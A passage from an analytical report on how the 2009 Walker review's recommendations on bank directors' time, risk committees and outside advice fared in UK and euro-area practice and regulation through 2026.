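Lloyds's estimate for an ordinary member with two committee seats rose only slightly in 14 years, from 34 days to 35–40. The time for the board itself grew by at least a quarter, and by 2024 it included two offsite meetings of two to three days each, but the estimate for audit committee membership fell from eight days to five or six. The audit committee chair's total of 40 to 50 days, including 15 to 18 for chairing the committee, was well above Walker's range, as Walker had expected for committee chairs.

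In all three letters, Lloyds said its estimate covered scheduled meetings, preparation, strategy sessions and the annual general meeting, but did not mention time spent with executives in the business. A director who followed Walker's advice on this would apparently have needed extra days.

Walker expected non-executives to be paid more, but Lloyds was slow to raise its base fee. The fee was £65,000 in 2010, when the bank promised to review it during the year, and was still £65,000 in 2013. It had reached £82,000 by September 2022, according to Lloyds Banking Group's *LBG Board Committees Fees* (2022). UK consumer prices rose by about half between 2010 and 2024, so even when the base fee reached £89,500, it was worth less in real terms than in 2010. The fee for sitting on the risk committee more than doubled, from £15,000 in 2013 to £34,300 in 2022, so Lloyds came to pay much more for committee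 work but not for the general duty of knowing the bank.

A director whose letter specifies a large number of days can still have several other commitments. With the subsidiary included, Bostock's role at Lloyds came to 65 to 75 days. In November 2025, Lloyds Banking Group announced in its *Notification under UK Listing Rule 6.4.9R* (2025) that he would also chair the fund manager Jupiter from April 2026, subject to regulatory approval, and would stay on the board of the energy company Centrica until the end of July at the latest. These jobs may well fit into an ordinary year, but they would be harder to combine in a market panic.

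NatWest Group's *Non-executive director appointment letter* (2022) and *Non-executive director appointment letter* (2026) both require the director to give "such time as is necessary" and specify no number of days. The role profile that comes with each letter might include one. If not, NatWest would not be following Walker, who wanted an agreed figure in the letter even for directors who gave less than 30 days.

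One advantage of NatWest's open-ended wording is that a director can't claim to have finished the year's work after, say, 34 days. The bank also formally assesses each non-executive after three years, including their time commitment. But Lloyds gets the same advantage by requiring directors to give all the time necessary, and it also provides an estimate that shareholders can check.

Lloyds and NatWest are only two of the five large UK banks, and HSBC, Barclays and Standard Chartered may ask for more or less time than Lloyds does. Still, the difference between Lloyds and NatWest suggests that stating a number never became a firm convention.

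### What euro-area directors declare

The euro area, where the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banking groups, has figures for many more directors. Banks there must declare how many days a proposed director will give. The ECB's 2019 *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (the euro area's bank supervision system) covered 586 assessments from 2018, including 63 of chairs.

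The average non-executive declared 22.2 days a year, and about a quarter declared fewer than ten. The average was 13 days at banks with assets below €3 billion and 37.3 at those above €100 billion. Directors without a committee seat declared 15.7 days, and those with one declared about 30. Chairs of risk or audit committees declared 33.8 days, only about three more than ordinary committee members. That gap is much smaller than at Lloyds, though the ECB's average includes many small banks.

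The best comparison for a major UK bank is the 37.3 days, slightly above the top of Walker's range. Large euro-area banks had reached that level without being subject to his recommendation, so he may have picked a number that big banks were moving towards anyway. The comparison is rough because the ECB's figures include subsidiaries and travel time, and some of the directors sit on supervisory boards that meet without the executives.

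The ECB also divided each director's days by the number of board meetings, and 37 per cent of non-executives had less than two days per meeting. If the meeting takes a day, that leaves less than a day per meeting for reading the papers and all other work, including committees and training. Around a quarter declared more than 240 days across all their posts, often because one was a full-time job. Directors with that workload would have very little time to spare if the bank got into trouble.

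The ECB's *Report on declared time commitment of non-executive directors in the SSM* (2026) repeated the exercise with 4,200 assessments made between early 2022 and early 2025. The average rose to 28 days, and to 52.7 at banks with more than €100 billion in assets. Lloyds's 35 to 40 days for an ordinary member would be low compared with the average at those large banks.

A few of the 2026 figures don't fit together. The average for the smallest banks is 30.3 days, higher than the average for all banks, although the ECB names bank size as one of the main reasons for giving more time. The ECB also gives two different averages for chairs, 64.2 and 56.9 days. The increase since 2019 is large enough that directors very likely did declare more time, but the 52.7 figure may not be exact.

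The increase may not mean that directors worked more. The ECB itself warned that the declarations may not fully reflect the time directors actually give. It can attach conditions or recommendations to an appointment when it has concerns about a director's time, and in 2018 it did so for about one in five of the non-executives it assessed. After it published the averages in 2019, every bank knew what a normal answer was, so a candidate who would previously have written 20 days had a good reason to write 30, whether or not they intended to work them.

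The same goes for the UK letters. A Lloyds director agrees to the estimate before attending any meetings, and in a quiet year a fast reader might finish the work in 25 days.

Even an accurate count of days would not show how directors used them. One director could spend all 33 days in meetings and reading the executives' papers, while another could spend ten of them talking to traders, branch staff and internal auditors. The second director would be more likely to learn something the executives had left out of their papers. Neither Lloyds's letters nor the ECB's averages show this difference.

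## Outside advice and internal support for the board risk committee

A non-executive who gives a bank 33 days a year learns about its risks mainly from papers that executives wrote. Walker wanted the board risk committee to have other sources. The chief risk officer would report to it directly, bank staff would help non-executives with their own questions, and the committee would consider asking outsiders for advice. He left the first two proposals almost unchanged after consultation but weakened the third. In July 2009 he expected risk committees to draw on outside input "in the normal course", but in November he asked them only to be "attentive to the potential added value" of seeking it.

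### Which banks had a risk committee in 2008

The final version of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* includes figures that Deloitte gathered from companies' 2008 annual reports. Half of the FTSE 100 banks had a board-level risk committee, compared with 63 per cent of the insurers and 19 per cent of all FTSE 100 companies. The percentages are consistent with three of six banks having one. One of the three seems to have been Standard Chartered, which used a single committee for audit and risk. Walker wanted separate committees for audit and risk, which only Barclays and Lloyds had.

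The same data list the board committees of three smaller banks that did not survive the crisis as independent companies.

| Bank | Board committee for risk, 2008 | What happened in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | Risk | No government shareholding |
| HSBC | None | No government shareholding |
| Lloyds | Risk oversight | Government bought a large stake |
| RBS | None | Government bought a large stake |
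| Standard Chartered | Audit and risk combined | No government shareholding |
| HBOS | None | Lloyds took it over |
| Alliance & Leicester | Risk | Santander took it over |
| Bradford & Bingley | Balance sheet management | Nationalised |
| Northern Rock | Risk | Nationalised |

Northern Rock had a risk committee and failed, while HSBC had none and survived. RBS and HBOS fit Walker's argument better, but nine banks are too few to show whether risk committees reduce risk, and researchers have since used larger samples. The list also omits how often each committee met and what it discussed.

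RBS disclosed nine committees below the board and HBOS twelve, most of them for a particular kind of risk, such as credit or funding, or for the bank's risk models. But apart from the audit committee, neither bank had a board committee where non-executives could ask about the bank's combined risk.

In July, Walker wanted the committee to take a view on the bank's capital. In November he widened its job to include liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when it needs it, and said the committee had to review the two together. Northern Rock's difficulty in borrowing shows why adding liquidity was sensible.

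### The chief risk officer

The chief risk officer was to be the committee's main source of information. If a business unit proposed a new product, the chief risk officer would judge whether it fitted the amount of risk the board had agreed to take, and could veto it where necessary.

Walker thought business units had tended to resent chief risk officers for vetoing profitable business, so he proposed safeguards for the role in Recommendation 24 of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*. The bank would need the board's agreement to remove the chief risk officer, and either the board's chair or the head of the remuneration committee would approve the officer's pay. The chief risk officer could also go straight to the chair of the risk committee, for example after a disagreement with the chief executive. RBS, by then majority-owned by the state, told Walker that it agreed with the safeguards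 on removal and pay.

These safeguards make it harder to punish a chief risk officer openly. They protect less against everyday pressure, because Walker kept a second reporting line to the chief executive or finance director. An executive who dislikes a warning can still cut the risk department's budget or leave the officer out of early discussions.

Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS who said the bank had dismissed him for raising concerns, wanted Walker to go further. He and Peter Hamilton, a barrister, proposed that risk management, compliance and internal audit report to a new non-executive responsible for "Oversight, Assurance and Ethics" instead of to executives. The non-executive would take the three department heads to meet the FSA at least four times a year.

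Walker replied that such ideas seemed to come from "very specific circumstances". In his view, if executives ignored a chief risk officer's concerns, the officer should raise them with the chair of the risk committee or of the board. Going to the FSA alone would be right only in the exceptional case that those chairs were inattentive too.

Walker's route keeps responsibility with the board, but the chief risk officer would have the difficult task of deciding that two senior people had failed before calling the regulator. Under Moore and Hamilton's plan, the meetings would have been routine, so attending one would not have amounted to an accusation. But their plan would have a non-executive oversee three departments, which would take far more than 36 days a year and make the role much like the full-time non-executive Walker had already rejected.

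The chief risk officer would also decide much of what the committee read. Walker thought audit committees needed large amounts of data, but risk committees needed a short account of the main issues. He warned against "a sequence of impenetrable slides" and wrote that a chief risk officer who could not produce a succinct presentation was probably wrong for the job.

A part-time director will get more from ten clear pages than from two hundred obscure ones, but whoever writes the ten pages chooses what to leave out. Walker's safeguards help when executives try to silence a chief risk officer who has seen a danger, but not when the chief risk officer has missed it, because the summary will then omit it too.

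Walker suggested two ways for non-executives to hear more than the summary. They could observe the executives' risk committee, and the board risk committee could meet without the chief executive, whose presence he described as "sometimes dominating". Both would cost little money, but observing another committee takes days that most non-executives don't have.

### Staff to help the non-executives

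Some respondents feared that Recommendation 2, on dedicated support for non-executives, would force banks to set up a rival to the company secretary's department, which organises the board's business. Walker explained in the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* that the chair and directors could choose the arrangement, provided that the support existed. Some companies already had dedicated support under the company secretary, which he thought practical. This support could also organise directors' training.

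Such a team might save a director a lot of time. A director puzzled by a figure for mortgage losses could ask the team for the previous five years' figures, or for an hour with the person who calculated them, without having to work out whom to call.

Internal support is less suited to giving a second opinion, because the staff are employees of the bank and their careers may depend on executives whose proposals they help directors question. Walker noted that many companies already needed the board's agreement to remove the company secretary, but he proposed no similar protection for these staff.

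Some people suggested to Walker that non-executives should regularly take outside advice on any subject. The Combined Code already gave them a right to expert advice, and the Institutional Shareholders' Committee, which represented large investors, wanted the Code to encourage them to use that right where they felt they needed to. Walker disagreed with making outside advice a regular expectation. He doubted that outsiders would be more dependable than a good secretariat, and thought they might cause "needless friction with the executive". He was prepared to make an exception only for risk.

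In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called for a properly resourced office for the chair, a narrower proposal than Recommendation 2. The extra staff would work for a chair who already spends 150 days at the bank. A risk committee member with 33 days would benefit only if the chair was willing to share those staff.

### What an outside adviser was supposed to do

Walker wanted the adviser to act as a sounding board for the risk committee. The adviser would reduce the main issues to short questions for the non-executives, and add to or check what the executives had told them. Walker thought this might be particularly useful if a new product left the committee baffled or undecided. In that case, he wanted the bank to delay or abandon the launch.

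His most specific suggestion concerned stress tests, in which a bank works out whether it could survive a bad event. The people running a test:

1. choose a scenario, such as a steep fall in house prices;
2. estimate what the bank would lose;
3. compare the loss with the bank's capital, and its need for cash with the cash it could raise.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £5 billion of capital. If the scenario makes 3 per cent of the loans worthless, the bank loses £3 billion and passes, but at 6 per cent it loses £6 billion and fails. The calculations may be correct in both cases, so a director who checks only the arithmetic will not discover that the scenario was too mild.

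Walker wanted the outside adviser to examine whether the bank had considered a wide enough range of unlikely but very damaging events. An outsider has some advantages here, because they have no stake in the bank's strategy and may have seen what other banks test. One chairman told Walker that good advice contributed to "insomnia in the board risk committee".

He also mentioned reverse stress tests, which start from the failure and work backwards. In the example, the bank's committee would assume the £5 billion had gone and ask what could have caused it. This makes it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, though somebody still has to think of the causes.

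It is uncertain how much an adviser would have helped before 2007. In the July draft of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, Walker gave a whole market drying up for a long period as an example of a risk that a bank might never have met before. An adviser who persuaded Northern Rock to test for that in 2006 would have been worth a very large fee, but one might instead have found that few other lenders tested for it and concluded that the bank was following normal practice. Walker accepted that advice could not guarantee protection against a wholly unforeseen shock, and that there was a limit to what any single bank could identify.

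### How the recommendation changed

In his July draft, Walker came close to making outside advice standard. He cited the "massive damage" that boards' misjudgements of risk had caused, and wanted boards to err on the side of taking advice. He removed both points from the November version. The table compares the wording in the two versions of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*.

| Subject | July 2009 | November 2009 |
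|---|---|---|
| Outside input to the risk committee (Recommendation 25) | Committee should expect to use it in the normal course | Committee should be attentive to its potential value |
| Advice and the board's duty of care | Taking advice "is" the course most consistent with the duty | Taking advice "might be seen as" that course |
| Who decides | The board decides whether to take advice | The board or the risk committee decides whether to take it, and from whom |
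| Acquisitions and disposals (Recommendation 26) | External advice, where appropriate and available | Independent external advice, where appropriate and available |
| Disclosure (Recommendation 27) | Whether the committee took advice, and its source | The same |

Under the July wording, a committee that never consulted an outsider would have had to explain why its circumstances were unusual. The November wording recommends that committees be "attentive", so a committee could briefly discuss taking outside advice, decide against it and still comply. Probably only a refusal to consider advice at all would clearly breach the recommendation.

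Walker still thought it a "reasonable presumption" that high-quality advice would help where it was available. The November version was slightly better in one respect, because it recognised that the risk committee itself could choose the adviser. An adviser the committee has chosen is less likely to worry about pleasing the chief executive than one the chief executive has hired.

He was firmer about published material. In Recommendation 23 he told risk committees to ensure that the bank had taken account of the state of the economy and the financial system, using assessments by bodies such as the Bank of England. Using these assessments costs nothing and raises no confidentiality problem. But they describe the whole financial system, so a committee can't use them to judge whether its own bank has understood its position in it.

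### The objections to outside advice

The most serious objection was that regular outside advice would undermine the chief risk officer. If the committee had a consultant check every important paper, executives might treat the chief risk officer's judgement as provisional, just when Walker was trying to give the role more authority.

Walker conceded in the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* that the best advice would in many cases come from inside the bank, provided that the risk function was independent of the executives when giving it. But non-executives who rely on the chief risk officer for their information are badly placed to judge that officer's independence, and an occasional outside check is one of the few ways to assess it.

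Walker could have answered more strongly by developing his own comparison with auditors. An external auditor checks the finance department's figures every year, and few people think this undermines the finance chief. Directors and managers accept the audit because it is routine and doesn't imply that anyone has done something wrong. Walker made outside advice on risk optional, which made a chief risk officer more likely to take a request for it as a sign of distrust. A second opinion can also support a chief risk officer whose warning the chief executive has dismissed.

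Walker made confidentiality a condition of using an adviser, since risk is central to a bank's strategy. But he also wanted committees to learn from "relevant experience elsewhere", and the advisers with the most relevant experience work for other banks. This makes the condition hard to satisfy, because advisers would have to use what they had learned from one client without revealing it to the next. Walker did not say how a bank could be confident that they would.

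Some boards doubted that outsiders had anything useful to add. Walker agreed that good advice might not always be available, and added "where it is available" to his presumption in favour of taking it. Scarcity is a fair reason not to require advice, especially if every large bank would be looking for an adviser at once. If a few firms advised all the banks, they might also give them the same blind spots. But scarcity is a weaker reason for abandoning the July wording, because its phrase "in the normal course" already allowed for exceptions.

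The insurer Aviva called the proposal sensible but wanted the committee to decide case by case when to use outside advice, and Walker adopted roughly that position. Walker added that a committee could not delegate its concerns about risk to an adviser, "however insightful and prescient the advice". The warning is useful because directors who have paid for a reassuring report may stop asking questions, much as some directors had relied on the financial experts on their own boards.

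Moore and Hamilton wanted Walker to bar the bank's auditor from advising the risk committee, because of the conflict of interest. An auditor who had helped the committee assess a risk might later have to report on how the bank had accounted for it, and would be reluctant to find a mistake. Walker printed their comment but did not add the ban. He required advice on acquisitions to be "independent", which may have been a partial response, but made no such change to the recommendation on ordinary advice.

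### Advice on acquisitions and disposals

Walker's case for independent advice was clearest when a bank was considering a major purchase or sale. The chief executive often wants the deal, and the investment bank advising on it may work for a contingency fee, paid in full only if the deal goes through. Walker described the danger as "a heady mix of enthusiasm" on both sides.

He proposed that the board first decide whether the deal, on set terms, was likely to be in the long-term interest of the company and its shareholders, and only then allow the executives and their investment bankers to start carrying it out. If the bankers began work first, the board would be deciding after months of effort and expense, when refusing would be much harder.

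In Recommendation 26, Walker gave the risk committee a part in the first decision by having it ensure that somebody carried out a due diligence appraisal, an investigation of what the bank would be buying or selling, with particular attention to risk. In the July draft of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, the committee would have overseen the appraisal. In the final recommendation it only ensures that one takes place, though Walker's supporting text still refers to the committee's oversight of the process.

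The case for outside advice is stronger here than in general. The committee has a specific question and a deadline, and it knows why the usual advisers might be biased. A fixed fee, payable whether or not the bank went ahead, would remove the most obvious source of that bias. Walker did not recommend a fixed fee, and he left the committee free to decide that outside advice was not "appropriate".

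### What banks had to disclose

Recommendation 27 gave shareholders a way to check on the risk committee by having it publish its own report in the annual accounts. The report would cover the bank's strategy and main risks, its stress tests, the committee's members and how often they met. The committee would also disclose whether it had taken external advice and, if so, from whom. Walker kept the request about advice unchanged in November, so a committee that took none would have to disclose that, even though he no longer expected committees to take any.

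Walker did not ask committees to disclose the subject of the advice, what it cost or whether the adviser also worked for the executives. He was stricter about the consultants who help boards evaluate their performance. Under Recommendation 12 in *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, a board would name the consultant, disclose any other business with the company and confirm that it had managed any conflict of interest. A risk adviser can have the same conflict, and a mistake about risk is likely to do a bank more harm than a flattering board evaluation.

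In his annex on what a risk report should contain, Walker lists an attendance record and whether the committee took any votes, but does not mention external advice. A company secretary who used the annex as a checklist could easily have left external advice out of the report.

Barclays Global Investors, a large fund manager, supported the reports but feared they would become "boilerplate" repeated each year. Walker told boards to avoid this. He decided against giving shareholders an advisory vote on the reports for the time being, because companies first needed some experience of writing them.

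### HSBC's first year with a risk committee

HSBC had no board risk committee in 2008. It set one up in February 2010, three months after Walker's final report, and linked the decision to his recommendations. Its disclosures for 2010 covered most of what he had asked for.

| What Walker wanted disclosed | What HSBC disclosed for 2010 |
|---|---|
| A separate risk committee report | Published with the annual accounts |
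| Members | Four, all independent non-executives |
| Number of meetings | Four |
| Scope and outcome of stress tests | The types of test, but no results in the committee's report |
| Whether the committee took external advice | Yes |
| Source of the advice | Cahill Gordon & Reindel, a US law firm, and Promontory Financial Group, a consultancy |

HSBC also disclosed the subject of the advice, although Walker had not asked banks to do so. Both firms advised on compliance in the United States, where regulators had ordered the bank's businesses that October to improve their controls against money laundering. This advice from specialist lawyers and consultants may well have been valuable, but it was very different from the job Walker had described, which was to look for dangers the bank had not thought of. HSBC did not mention an outsider helping the committee to choose or challenge its stress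 scenarios.

The committee also considered the risks of a proposed acquisition in 2010. It discussed a report from the head of mergers and acquisitions and other senior managers involved in the deal, and HSBC disclosed no independent adviser. Walker's wording allowed this, since he wanted outside advice only where appropriate and available. But the committee got its information from the people working on the deal, which was the situation Recommendation 26 was meant to improve.

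HSBC found some experience within its own group. The committee invited John Trueman, who chaired the risk and audit committees of a subsidiary, HSBC Bank plc, to attend its meetings because of his knowledge of risk in financial services. He already knew the business but was not on the parent company's board, so he could bring a somewhat different view. As a director within the group, though, he would not have known much more than his colleagues about how other banks were testing their risks.

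Three of the new committee's four members also sat on the audit committee, and both committees reviewed the bank's internal controls. Walker had preferred overlap between the committees to gaps between them, so this was consistent with his advice. The new committee gave risk its own meetings and agenda, but the shared members had to find time for both committees.

HSBC disclosed more about the firm that reviewed its board than about the two that advised its risk committee. Oliver Wyman reviewed the board in 2010, with a particular focus on risk management, and concluded that it operated effectively. HSBC disclosed that Oliver Wyman also sold strategic consultancy to the group, so shareholders could decide how much weight to give that conclusion. It did not say whether the risk committee's advisers did other work for the group.

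One year at HSBC, one of five large UK banks, cannot establish how common outside advice became. It does show that the number of banks disclosing an adviser would be a poor measure of whether they did what Walker wanted. HSBC would count as a success even though its advisers worked on a compliance problem, and so would a bank that paid an expert to challenge its stress tests. A bank with an excellent chief risk officer and no adviser would count as a failure.

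HSBC's *Board committees* web page still lists a Group Risk Committee separate from the Group Audit Committee, and describes a clearer division of work than in 2010. The audit committee now oversees internal controls, with input from the risk committee.

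## How the recommendations became codes, rules and supervisory checks

Walker's time recommendations, 30 to 36 days for several non-executives and two-thirds of a working year for the chair, never became rules. Some of his other ideas did. Large UK banks must now have a board risk committee and ensure it can get outside expert advice, and their directors can hold only a few other directorships. These duties came mostly from European law, although Walker had expected the FRC and the FSA to put his recommendations into effect.

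### Who was supposed to act

Annex 14 of the final text of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* lists who should carry out each recommendation. In most cases, the FRC would put measures suitable for all listed companies into its Code or guidance, and the FSA would add whatever applied only to financial firms. Walker assigned the recommendations on time commitment, support for non-executives and outside advice to both bodies. He expected the FRC to cover advice in the Turnbull guidance on reviewing internal controls rather than in the Code itself. He left the annual risk report, including the disclosure of outside advice, to the government, which would "consider options".

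Walker's annex summarised each recommendation in a few words and left out the numbers. It called for "an appropriate amount of time" from the chair and a greater time commitment from the non-executives. This was probably just abbreviation, since the full recommendations kept the figures. But dividing the recommendations between the code and the FSA made the figures harder to adopt. They were meant for major banks and did not suit a code for all listed companies, so only the FSA could have adopted them.

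### The 2010 Code

The FRC published its revised code in May 2010 and renamed it the UK Corporate Governance Code. It did not specify how many days directors should spend on the role. Under a new principle, all directors should be able to give the company enough time to do their job effectively.

The more detailed provisions on time mostly repeated the old Combined Code. Companies were to state the expected time commitment in a non-executive's letter of appointment and in the chair's job specification, and directors were to disclose their other significant commitments. Listed companies had been required to do this, or explain why not, since 2003. A bank that complied with the old Code before the crisis had very little to change.

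The FRC also kept directors' right to independent professional advice at the company's expense, and let them judge when they needed it. It did not require companies to have a risk committee or to publish a report from one. The provisions all still applied on a comply-or-explain basis.

### What the FSA adopted

In January 2010, the FSA consulted on its own response in *Effective corporate governance*. It agreed that chairs and non-executives of major firms had to commit substantial time, but proposed only guidance. The FSA's Handbook contained rules, which firms had to obey, and guidance, which explained how the FSA expected to apply the rules and was not binding by itself.

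Nearly all of the 55 respondents who answered the question about time commitment supported some guidance, but they disagreed about what it should contain. Some thought that even a non-executive's basic responsibilities took at least three days a month, and found the FSA's wording too vague. Others feared that 30 to 36 days would become the yardstick for small, low-risk firms. A few opponents argued that a director's contribution mattered more than an arbitrary number of days, and that the firm and the director should agree on the time commitment themselves.

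The FSA's final policy, published that September and also called *Effective corporate governance* (2010), did not set a figure for the time required. It added "adequate time" to the test of whether a candidate was fit and proper for the job. For chairs and non-executives, the FSA could also consider how the firm had worked out the time needed.

This guidance had more force than most because the law allowed the FSA to approve only people it considered fit and proper, so it could in principle reject a candidate who was too busy. Its weakness was that each bank set the standard for its own directors. A bank that asked for 40 days and found someone with 35 had an obvious problem, while a bank that asked for only 20 and found someone with 20 did not. The FSA could question a figure that looked too low, but it had set no number of its own to compare it with.

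The table shows what the FSA did with each of the six recommendations on time and advice.

| Recommendation | FSA's response in 2010 | What the FSA left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2: support for non-executives | No new rule; supervisors would consider the quality of board training | Dedicated support |
| 3: non-executives' time | Guidance on adequate time | 30 to 36 days |
| 7: chair's time | The same guidance, and a plan to approve chairs separately from other directors | Two-thirds of working time; priority in an emergency |
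| 25: outside input on risk | Guidance to stay alert to the need for expert advice, and to obtain what is necessary | Any mention that the expert should be external |
| 26: acquisitions and disposals | Guidance that a risk committee would typically oversee and challenge due diligence | Independent external advice |
| 27: disclosure of advice | No action | All of it |

In his final wording, Walker asked risk committees only to be attentive to the value of outside input. The FSA was firmer in one respect, as its guidance was for committees to make sure they received the expert advice they needed. But a committee could do this by asking the bank's own specialists, and so miss the outside view that Walker had wanted.

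The FSA did not make risk committees compulsory either, though it named FTSE 100 banks and insurers as examples of firms that should have one. Some respondents wanted stronger guidance for any firm whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The FSA declined, reasoning that its guidance concerned what was appropriate for the firm itself, and that a firm that managed its own risks robustly should not endanger others. The FSA overlooked Walker's reason for treating banks differently, which was that taxpayers may have to cover the worst losses.

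### The approval interview

The FSA's most practical check on a director's time was the interview it held with some candidates before they took up a post. It had introduced these interviews in October 2008, before Walker began his review, for "significant influence functions", the roles with most control over a firm. In the January consultation, the FSA explained how the process worked:

1. The firm checks the candidate and applies for approval, with details of the role and why the candidate suits it.
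2. FSA staff look into the candidate's honesty, reputation and finances, and consult the firm's supervisors.
3. They decide whether to hold an interview. At larger or riskier firms, they consider one for the chair, the senior independent director and the heads of the audit, risk and remuneration committees, among others.
4. A panel questions the candidate for about 90 minutes on the firm's strategy and risks, and on what the role involves. For key roles at the largest firms, the panel includes a senior adviser on governance.
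5. The FSA approves the candidate, sometimes with a training plan, or discusses its concerns with the firm and the candidate.
6. The firm can then withdraw the application. If it persists, an internal committee decides whether to issue a private warning notice, which the candidate and firm can contest before a second committee and finally a tribunal.

The panel could ask whether the candidate had the capacity for the role alongside other commitments. This would expose an obvious problem, such as a proposed chair with a full-time job elsewhere. But the panel could judge only what the candidate planned, and could not know how many days they would give two years later. Supervisors later reviewed directors' performance, though the FSA did not describe counting the days directors gave to the role.

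The FSA's interview process may have influenced the banks more than the candidates. The FSA said it might not need to interview a candidate if the firm had done its own checks properly, so nomination committees had a reason to review the candidate's schedule first.

By late January 2010, the FSA had held 332 interviews and 25 candidates had withdrawn, or about 8 per cent, according to *UK's Financial Services Authority Outlines Latest Steps To Address Corporate Governance* (2010), a press release reproduced by Mondo Visione. Personnel Today reported 172 interviews and 18 withdrawals in the first twelve months, which leaves 160 interviews and seven withdrawals for the following months. The lower rate may mean that firms had begun to choose candidates more carefully, or that some of the later candidates had not yet withdrawn.

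The FCA (2014) later released figures by role. These are the ones for non-executives, at financial firms of all kinds.

| | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executive candidates interviewed | 109 | 113 | 112 | 44 |
| Withdrew after the interview | 4 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Withdrew without an interview | 3 | 9 | 10 | 3 |

Between September 2009 and March 2013, the regulator refused none of the candidates it interviewed, in any role (FCA, 2013). The interview could still keep weak candidates out by prompting firms to withdraw them. Firms had good reason to do so early, since a refusal was more likely than a withdrawal to become public. Some firms probably withdrew candidates because they expected the regulator to refuse them.

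Others were not, and the figures don't distinguish them. Candidates might withdraw because the panel had doubts, because they got a better offer, or because they learned in the interview how much work the job involved. The figures don't give reasons, so they can't show whether any candidate withdrew for lack of time. They also leave out anyone a bank never put forward because it expected the FSA to object, which may have been the largest effect. And they can't show whether the approved directors were any better than those the FSA would have approved without an interview.

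The number of interviews for all roles later fell from 413 in 2010 to 129 in the first nine months of 2019 (FCA, 2020). The FSA's plan to approve chairs separately from other non-executives seems to have been delayed. It was due to start in May 2011, but the 2012 figures still have no separate entry for chairs.

### The limit on directorships

Europe's lawmakers approached the problem from the other side. They did not say how much time a bank director had to give, but limited how many other posts the director could hold. Article 91 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive (CRD4) requires all bank directors to commit sufficient time. Since July 2014, a director of a significant bank has also had to stay within one of two limits:

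- one executive directorship and two non-executive directorships; or
- four non-executive directorships.

The seat on the bank's board counts towards the total. All posts within one corporate group count as a single directorship, and posts at charities and other mainly non-commercial organisations do not count. A regulator can allow one extra non-executive post. The UK put these limits into its own rules and kept them after leaving the European Union.

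The limit is binding and easy to check, so it clearly improves on "adequate time", but it is also generous. Judging by the posts MPs listed in 2009, it would have allowed both of the non-executives they criticised to stay. One, the chief executive of United Utilities, had one executive and one non-executive post, and the other, the chair of British American Tobacco, had exactly four non-executive posts.

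The limit on directorships counts each one equally, however much time it takes. Four ordinary bank seats at 33 days each take 132 days, which fits into a working year of 225, but four bank chairs at 150 days each would take 600. An executive with a full-time job and two 33-day seats would need 291 days. The count is even less informative when boards in the same group count as one post. Lloyds expected 65 to 75 days from Nathan Bostock for two boards that count as one. The duty to commit sufficient time has to cover these cases, but it is as vague as the FSA's guidance was.

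The same directive did more to advance Walker's proposals on risk. Under Article 76, a significant bank must have a risk committee made up entirely of directors with no executive role, which is stricter than the non-executive majority he had asked for. The bank must also give the committee adequate access to information about its risks and, "if necessary and appropriate", to external expert advice. A bank could therefore break the law by refusing to pay for an adviser its committee needed, but the decision to ask for one stayed with the committee, as Walker had left it in November 2009.

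### Personal responsibility for chairs

In 2010 the FSA also proposed deleting guidance on the limits of non-executives' liability, so that they would feel more exposed if they failed to challenge the executives. Just over half of the 54 respondents on that point objected, many because they feared it would deter good candidates. In its September policy, the FSA compromised by deleting only part of the guidance. It confirmed that it would not hold directors liable for a firm's failings if they had adequately carried out their own responsibilities.

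The Senior Managers Regime, which Parliament created after the Banking Standards Commission's report, went further for some directors and less far for others. Since March 2016, a bank has needed the regulators' approval before appointing a chair, a senior independent director or the chair of a main board committee, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. The chair is normally responsible for leading the board's work on the bank's culture and for directors' training. The chair of the risk committee is responsible for protecting the risk function's independence and overseeing its performance. A named person therefore now has to notice if executives are sidelining the chief risk officer.

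To punish a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, a regulator has to show that:

- the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was responsible for that part of its business; and
- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

Parliament originally intended to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. The government announced in October 2015 that it would drop this reversal of the burden of proof, and Parliament changed the law in May 2016, two months after the regime began.

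The time a risk committee chair gives the bank is evidence of whether he or she met the duty to take reasonable steps. Giving ten days in a quiet year would not by itself breach this duty, but a chair who gave ten days in a year of obvious trouble would struggle to show that he or she had met it.

The regime removed a check on ordinary non-executives. The FSA had approved every non-executive in advance and could consider their other commitments. Since 2016, banks have had to assess non-executives who hold no chair role themselves and notify the regulators, who no longer approve these appointments. Walker's recommendation of 30 to 36 days had covered these non-executives as well as committee chairs.

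The PRA explained what it expects of whole boards in a 2016 supervisory statement on board responsibilities. Such statements are not rules. The PRA wants non-executives to have the time, knowledge and information to hold the executives to account, but it does not specify a number of days.

It is unclear whether a UK regulator has ever refused to approve a bank director, or punished one, specifically for giving too little time. Some well-known cases against non-executives had other grounds, such as the FCA's 2018 ban on Paul Flowers, the former chair of the Co-operative Bank, for personal misconduct. The nearest thing to enforcement is probably the ECB's practice of attaching conditions or recommendations to appointments when it is concerned that a director has too little time.

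A regulator would find it hard to bring a case against a director over time alone. The rules set no minimum, so the regulator would have to prove that the director's hours were inadequate for that bank in that year, and few directors record their hours. An undisclosed conflict of interest is much easier to prove.

### The rules in December 2026

The duty to commit sufficient time, the limit on directorships and the requirement for a risk committee apply alongside the Senior Managers Regime, which the government and regulators have been simplifying. They began consulting in July 2025 with HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) and parallel papers from the PRA and FCA. Most of the first changes, which did not need new legislation, took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

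One of them affects what happens when a chair leaves unexpectedly. Previously, a stand-in could serve without approval for up to 12 weeks, which had to cover both the application and the regulators' decision. Now the bank has 12 weeks to apply, and the regulators then have up to three months to decide. An unapproved person could therefore lead a bank's board for nearly six months, though the conduct rules for senior managers apply to them from the start. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) rejected requests for 24 to 26 weeks because banks should plan for vacancies they can foresee.

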